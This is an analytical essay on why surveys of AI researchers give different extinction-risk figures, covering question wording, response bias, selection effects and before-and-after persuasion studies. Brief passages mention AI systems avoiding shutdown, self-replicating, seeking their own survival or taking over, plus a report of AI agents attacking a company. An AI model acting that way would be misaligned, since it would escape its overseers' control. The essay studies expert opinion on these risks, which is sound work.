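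It also can't reveal the opinions of people who never replied. A researcher who considers talk of human extinction silly might ignore any survey about the future of AI, and excluding the most engaged respondents doesn't supply that researcher's answers. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave the tens of thousands of non-respondents a link for explaining why they hadn't replied, and 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. She accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

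Most importantly, her defence is about the level of concern in 2023. A bias that stays the same from round to round distorts every level but leaves the changes roughly correct, whereas a growing bias produces a change by itself. Fewer people answered in 2024, and AI risk had become a more familiar and divisive topic, so AI Impacts would need to repeat these checks on the fourth round before using them to defend the rise since 2023.

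Critics have also attacked the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. A related worry is that respondents who write 5% might mean a minute probability. Grace replies that they would then more naturally write 0% or 1%. Another study found that people gave far lower probabilities when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". Even if the question inflates the answers, that doesn't explain a rise between two rounds that used the same question.

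### All tasks and all occupations

The survey has two questions about when machines will outperform people. One is about every task (HLMI), and the other is about every occupation (full automation of labour). HLMI and full automation should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks, but in the fourth round respondents put HLMI in 2042 and full automation in 2098.

| Round | All tasks | Years away | All occupations | Years away |
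|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for this gap. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. In the question about occupations, which follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, respondents also name an occupation they expect machines to take over last. Thinking about these cases may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also be estimating when companies will actually replace their workers, although they are told to consider only feasibility.

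Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked for a number of years for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for each number of years put it 34 years away. The published date weights the two groups equally.

People who cite the results can easily mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the gap as an example of a framing effect, but describes HLMI as machines that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and describes a much less capable machine than one that does everything better and more cheaply than people.

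Even with a gap of 56 years between two versions of the question, the survey could measure a shift of five years if the gap stayed constant, because it would cancel out when one round is compared with the next. But the table shows that the gap changes. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks came one year closer and the date for all occupations moved 26 years further away, so the survey can't establish even the direction in which opinion moved over that period.

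Since 2022 the two versions have agreed much more closely, at least in proportion to the time remaining. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for full automation by 35%. From 2023 to 2024, they fell by 25% and 20%. Different respondents answered the two versions, so this is reasonable evidence that researchers really came to expect both sooner. It also suggests that the number of years in a shift depends mostly on the question, since the same change in outlook from 2023 to 2024 appears as five years for HLMI and 18 for full automation.

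Portfolio reports that the horizon for HLMI shrank by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, from 45 years to 18. Eight of those years are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to an earlier forecast date.

Forecasts of specific achievements moved less. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, can be compared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Distant dates have more room to move, and respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years. Still, if researchers had revised their general view of AI because of what it could already do, one might expect more agreement about the specific things it would do next. Some may have come away from 2023 with a stronger feeling that everything was speeding up, without changing their views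 on specific tasks much.

Like the AI Futures dates, the HLMI date doesn't measure worry. It moved 13 years earlier in 2023, while the median on the general extinction question stayed at 5%. That year, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The results of the fourth round came out in the same month as several researchers' public warnings about AI, and about two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. The answers were some 20 months old by then, so they provide a baseline from before the events of summer 2026 but can't show how researchers reacted to those events. Portfolio used the answers as evidence that the concern was not new. To find out whether the concern has grown since, AI Impacts would need to run a fifth round, preferably with the same questions and at least as many replies.

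## Why surveys of AI researchers report 3%, 10% and 25%

Besides the AI Impacts median of 10%, people quote two other figures as the opinion of AI experts. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and found that 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 found a median probability of 25%. The three surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so their figures don't show that experts have quickly become more worried.

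| | UCL | AI Impacts | Safety leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June–July 2024 | December 2024 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 1,580 authors from six leading venues | 59 people at a meeting on existential risk |
| Question | What one thing most worries you about AI? | How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment? | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? |
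| Figure | 3% named existential risk | Median 10% | Median 25% |

The 3% is a share of people, whereas the other two figures are probabilities.

### The UCL survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares researchers' attitudes with the public's. The team compiled a list of 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random sample of 99,516, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. People started 7,595 surveys, which gives the reported response rate of 7.6%. They finished 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of the number invited. About three quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

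The 3% comes from the open question, which 3,718 people answered. The team tried sorting the answers with software, but the results were unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team then reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

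The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team classed the answers of about 126 people (3.4%) as existential risk, but it had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One person worried about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which the team did not count as existential risk, although the AI Impacts question treats permanent and severe disempowerment as comparable to extinction. Since the categories can overlap, between 4.0% and 10.4% of respondents gave an answer in at least one of these four categories.

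O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. They think most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people will use it, but they warn against reading too much into the results. The figures support their claim that researchers' greatest worries are varied and mostly about the near future. Karanam goes further, answering the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not". But the open question asked only for each person's greatest worry, and people can have several. Karanam also notes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group mentioned control or alignment.

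Another question in the same survey shows how much the format matters. Tech Brew (2025) reported that when researchers could tick any number of harms on a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news. Only 8.8% of the open answers mentioned misinformation. A reader who saw only the second figure might think few AI researchers cared about misinformation.

### The greatest worry and the probability

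The share of researchers who name a risk as their greatest worry is not a reliable measure of how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction can still name misinformation, perhaps because they are certain it is already doing harm or feel they can do something about it. Someone else may put extinction at 0.5% and name it first because nothing else would be as bad. If all researchers were like the first person, the median probability of extinction would be 10% and nobody would name it, whereas if they were all like the second, the median would be 0.5% and everyone would.

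The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers resemble the first person. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the round with the 10% median, 46% had substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% about AI that causes a catastrophe, compared with the 83% for false information. Far more researchers were thus concerned about misinformation than about catastrophe, even though the group gave catastrophe a substantial probability. The article also concludes that UCL's 3% does not refute the AI Impacts figures.

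Rankings have another limitation for tracking change, because their total is fixed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks in late 2025 and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When the experts named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of them, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If everyone picks three of the 24 risks, each risk is picked by 12.5% of experts on average, however worried they are.

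For the same reason, if mass layoffs led more researchers to name job losses in the UCL survey, the share naming existential risk could fall even if everyone's p(doom) rose.

### The dispute between Grace and the UCL team

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object to AI Impacts asking researchers for a probability. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts, which runs the survey, focuses on existential risk.

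Critics of these surveys have a point about uncertainty, because a median can't include people who decline to give an estimate. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Some said 60–80%, others said the risk was low, and a third group thought far too little was known to give an estimate. The complaint that the surveys neglect other ways of thinking about risk is weaker, since AI Impacts also asks researchers how concerned they are about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control.

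The team published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) in March 2025. In October that year, Grace wrote that the UCL survey was 53% larger than her 2023 survey but worse in most ways that mattered. She had four main criticisms:

- The response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers. Her 15% includes everyone who answered anything, so the fairer comparison is with UCL's 7.6%. Among those who got to the end, the rates were about 14% and 5%. UCL's rate is still only about half of hers at best.
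- The team did not report efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. This is largely fair. The reminders may have helped, but the 2026 paper only acknowledges that there was probably some self-selection.
- It was unclear how the team had chosen whom to survey. The 2026 paper answers this by giving the categories, the dates and the random selection.
- The team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The paper says it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, so more than 1,000 people apparently finished without ticking it.

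In the 2026 paper, the team's only direct reply is a footnote that calls Grace's post "an interesting response" on the two surveys' methods.

Grace's criticisms are reasons to trust the exact percentages less, but a better response rate would probably not have raised the 3% to anywhere near a majority. Even if people whose greatest worry was existential risk had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be below 7%. Grace also writes in the same post that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than human extinction, which is what the UCL team found.

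### The 59 safety leaders

The 25% comes from 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 and allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their mean was higher, at 34%, because nine of them gave 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

The leaders were asked a question that resembled the AI Impacts one but did not say that AI had to be the cause. One respondent was thinking mainly of the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The question also had a deadline of 2100, while the general AI Impacts question has none. The deadline should lower the leaders' figure, and including other causes should raise it.

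The surveys probably differ most in who answered them. People who think AI will probably be catastrophic are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and the organisers acknowledged that this probably skewed the results. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, and guessed that those views represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

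Selection alone could account for the whole difference between the two surveys, without anyone having changed their mind. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, a quarter of the answers were 25% or higher, as Hanania notes. The median among the more worried half of respondents was therefore about 25%, the same as the safety leaders' median.

The leaders' priorities also differed from what their probabilities might suggest. When asked whether their field should put more or fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, they leaned slightly towards fewer, averaging −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. They strongly favoured more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Someone can think a risk is large and still believe that other work has a greater need for additional resources.

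### Whether knowing about AI safety makes people worried

Safety leaders might also be more worried because they know arguments that other researchers have never encountered. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether people who know more are also more concerned. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

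Field asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of this term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

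Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But worry could equally lead people to read about safety, and a researcher who finds the subject silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. The small group of safety researchers could also produce much of the correlation. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety, so they were bound to know the terms, and they strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, rating it 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they scored two points higher on the familiarity scale, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.25, that difference would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

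An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether ignorance causes scepticism. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, three warning about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but no text had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against that idea, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and a short excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

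The choice of question can also make the same group look worried or calm. Before the reading, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### How joining surveys creates a false trend

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers whose views never change, 90 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the other ten, who lead AI safety organisations, put it at 25%. Three of the 100 would name extinction as their greatest worry.

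Suppose that in the summer of 2024 a pollster asks all hundred people what worries them most, and 3% say extinction. In February 2026, another pollster asks only the ten safety leaders for the probability of extinction, and their median answer is 25%. A journalist who charts both figures as "expert concern about extinction" will show concern rising eightfold in less than two years. Asking all hundred for a probability in 2024 would have given a median of 10%. Asking only the ten safety leaders for one would have given 25%, and the chart would be flat.

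The same mistake can hide a real rise in concern. Suppose the UCL team repeats its question in 2027 and 5% name existential risk. That would be an increase from 3.4%, but a chart that starts with the safety leaders' 25% would show a fall from 25% to 5%.

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Comparing this with UCL's 3% would give a false twentyfold rise in a little over two years, because a person can find something plausible while thinking it unlikely. Almost half of the same researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

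## Before and after an argument: the forecasting tournament and the Harvard event

Asking the same people before and after they hear an argument can show how far it changed their views, provided nothing else changed their views in the meantime. A chart that joins surveys of different people can't show how far any one person's view changed. Researchers have tried the before-and-after approach with questions about AI, over periods ranging from about an hour to several months.

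### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one of the longest attempts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI or another threat, such as nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about nearer events.

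The organisers hoped that the two groups would converge. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the experts would bring knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, and teams would compete for cash prizes. Participants also had incentives to share persuasive arguments. But nobody can check forecasts for 2100 until then, so the prizes could not directly reward accuracy on the questions that mattered most.

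At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

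They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, especially on distant questions where no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone may sincerely believe that the danger comes late. But the same people also overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts would be, which that belief doesn't explain.

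The median can stay stable even when individuals change their estimates. One expert who took part later recalled persuading quite a few people to raise theirs, partly by clearing up misunderstandings of the questions, though he thought the overall change was small. Someone who raises an estimate because they now understand the question has not changed their view of AI.

### When the short-run forecasts came due

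Later events gave both groups another reason to reconsider their forecasts. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
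|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results give only limited support to the experts' view of extinction. They share a cause, faster progress than people expected, so they count for less than four independent tests. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technologies such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity. People's short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with their long-run estimates of risk.

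The follow-up scored old forecasts but reported no new estimates of extinction risk, so it can't show whether the superforecasters became more worried after their mistake. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, whom it questions repeatedly.

### Eight weeks of debate

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worry. Others suspected that the experts rarely talked to thoughtful sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with what it calls an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

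*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with an opponent in which the two had to summarise each other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

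| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly become more worried. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typing error.

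The concerned group may not have been more persuadable, even though six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Only one of the six named a consideration about the risk itself, the rate at which other species died out after humans arrived. Three said they lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March, and one of these three had gone from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which didn't necessarily count as a catastrophe because the study's definition required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sixth gave no reason.

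The five-point fall in the median doesn't show how much the debate changed people's views, because the study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the same news without debating. But by the end both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing the final median risks by these medians gives an approximate risk, once it exists, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Learning that such AI was certain to arrive would therefore hardly raise the sceptics' estimate of the total risk. This may be why a forecaster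 could badly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still see little reason to fear extinction.

### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. They then forecast how likely the most promising ones were and what their estimates would be if each occurred.

One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more worried. Without such a finding, the concerned group would be less worried, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents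 only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

The average is small partly because dramatic news is unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question that would be fairly informative by their measures. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it didn't happen, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% might go to 3.37% if some event happened and 0.41% if it didn't. In both examples, today's estimate equals the probability-weighted average of the possible later estimates, as it should, and neither event brings the person close to the other camp's estimate.

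The two groups also tended to want different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that important evidence has appeared. Conformity could also explain it. In either case, when one person changes their mind, several others may follow.

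The forecasts of sceptics and concerned participants moved much closer together when the question changed than when they debated it. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as very low human well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high, so a low forecast did not mean they were calm about AI.

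Small changes are not unusual in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group felt each theory had evolved a little.

### An evening at Harvard

A much shorter argument seems to have had a larger effect on a different audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for the next 13.

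Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. To calculate averages, the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

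About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 answered afterwards. The researchers could match 89 people across both surveys and left out the rest. Among those 89, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the shift look about three times as large as the change in the mean. As with round numbers in the AI Impacts surveys, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median a long way. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

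| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the subject moved more, as one would expect if new information caused the change, since someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. The experts' apparent move in the other direction is based on two people. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just heard something surprising may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

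The audience was far from typical even before Soares spoke. Its mean of 50.5% was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although the assumption of unimpeded development may have raised it. People who attend a talk on why AI might kill everyone are probably more open to the idea than people who don't. The measured rise may also overstate the change in the whole audience if people who disliked the talk skipped the second survey. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey had kept their original answers, the average rise across all 129 of its respondents would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

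### The pressure to report having been moved

Participants in a before-and-after study can often guess what result the organisers hope for. Psychologists call the influence of such guesses a demand effect. At Harvard, people answered the same questions before and after an hour's discussion of an argument for alarm. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have pressured people to report more worry, and that anonymous answers would reduce the pressure without removing it. Soares was also the speaker, and he co-wrote both the book and the study.

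People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them, which the paper treats as a sign that their beliefs really changed. But someone who only wanted to seem persuaded could also report a higher risk and greater confidence, so this result doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness. People may also repeat the answer they remember giving an hour earlier in order to seem consistent, which would make the measured change too small.

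In Field's experiment with short readings, some participants read an ordinary news article instead of a warning, providing the comparison group that the Harvard event lacked. If answering twice made people sound more worried, this group's stated worry should have risen too, but the groups were too small to show a modest effect. A short passage also gives people no chance to raise objections and hear replies.

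In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates drew all but five of them from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. In the interviews, Gates put to them the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intend and that such systems will have reasons to avoid being shut off.

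Gates emailed 86 of them five to six months later and got 82 replies, so it is unlikely that only the enthusiasts responded. Of the participants in the follow-up, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to change researchers' minds through conversation.

However, the follow-up question was a yes-or-no one about being affected, so it did not measure by how much or in which direction. A researcher could say yes because they had learned what alignment means and still think the risk negligible. Some may also have said yes out of kindness to the person asking, who had tried to interest them in the subject. Few of the people Gates invited agreed to an interview, and Gates thought this made the sample friendlier than average.

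Selection can also enter after the interviews begin. When Gates asked participants whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, 24 of 58 said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have done so, which inflated the share. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later. That could mean that their beliefs had changed, or that some people are more willing than others to describe a conversation as influential.

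### One in fifteen million

Changing the answer format can affect answers more than any of these arguments. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported a survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside the tournament. The median graduate put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave respondents from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median probability of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The first median is 15,000 times the chance of the lightning death in the example, and the second is one-fiftieth of it.

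The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change had more effect. It also doesn't show which answer was closer to what people believed. The percentage format may lead people to pick a small whole number without thinking about how large a probability that is, but the lightning example may equally have suggested that very small numbers were appropriate.

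Grace doubts that this undermines her surveys of AI researchers, since she thinks anyone who meant a minute probability would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. To her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once. If 5% meant almost nothing, it would also be hard to say what the many answers of 10% or 50% meant. People who have thought a lot about advanced AI, and so have had more chance to notice such a mistake, give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of others.

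Her point about whole numbers is less convincing than the rest, since the graduates' median was 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. The stronger defence is that AI researchers may not answer as the public does. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would test this.

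Changing the format divided the graduates' median by about 750,000, whereas eight weeks of discussion multiplied the sceptics' median by 1.2 and divided the concerned group's by 1.25. Even the initial gap between the two camps was only 250-fold. In percentage points, though, the graduates' median fell by about five, as did the concerned group's. Which change seems larger depends on whether one thinks the difference between 5% and one in 15 million matters more than the difference between 25% and 20%.

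An answer format can hide a real change in people's estimates, even if it need not create a false one when it stays the same before and after an argument. At Harvard, the lowest option was "under 5%", so someone whose estimate rose from one in 15 million to 4% would have ticked the same box both times.

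## The same people asked again: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tracks experts' opinions as they read the news. In the tournament, the debates and the evening at Harvard, by contrast, somebody was trying to change the participants' minds. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, has sent the same people new forecasting questions about once a month. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions every year.

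### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They included 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it looked for highly cited scientists, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study technology and think tank staff. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists took part. Invitees could also recommend colleagues. The panel has two comparison groups, one of 60 superforecasters and one of about 1,400 members of the US public.

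Each survey has five or six questions and comes with background information. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The people who accepted differed from those invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and effort where they do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting some people's answers more heavily, and found that the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, although the correction works only if, for instance, the company employees who answered think like those who didn't.

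Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations can change what a forecast seems to mean. In one survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of forecasting skill by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on this subject. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many who expected an early win also wrote that it would mean little, because the benchmark contains many questions about weather, sport and finance that suit a machine. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute's full report mentioned the same doubts. If the median date moved to 2027 next year, the explanations could help show whether superforecasters had come to think more highly of AI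 or less highly of the benchmark.

### The first repeated question

The first question the institute repeated was about AI's effect on society by the end of 2040. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver proposed to rank inventions by impact. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level has a multiple of the impact of the one below. The scale has ten levels, and panellists divide 100% probability among the top six. Level 5 is an invention that matters within its category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers. Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the video recorder, and level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as the printing press. Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

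Panellists first answered in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, in the panel's eighth survey (Wave 8). The table shows the average probabilities that all experts gave in each wave. The second column of figures comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
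| Level 7 or lower | 37% | 30% |
| Level 8 (technology of the century) | 31% | 35% |
| Level 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% |

These averages include people who answered only once, so a change in who answered could have shifted the averages. The institute also compared the two sets of answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. For each person it used the expected level, which is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Someone who gives 20% to level 7, 50% to level 8, 20% to level 9 and 10% to level 10 has an expected level of 8.2.

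| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The wording and the deadline were the same in both waves. The superforecasters also moved closer to the experts, and the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Four months of organised argument in the tournament had produced no such convergence on extinction, but people may find it easier to agree that AI will matter than that it will kill everyone.

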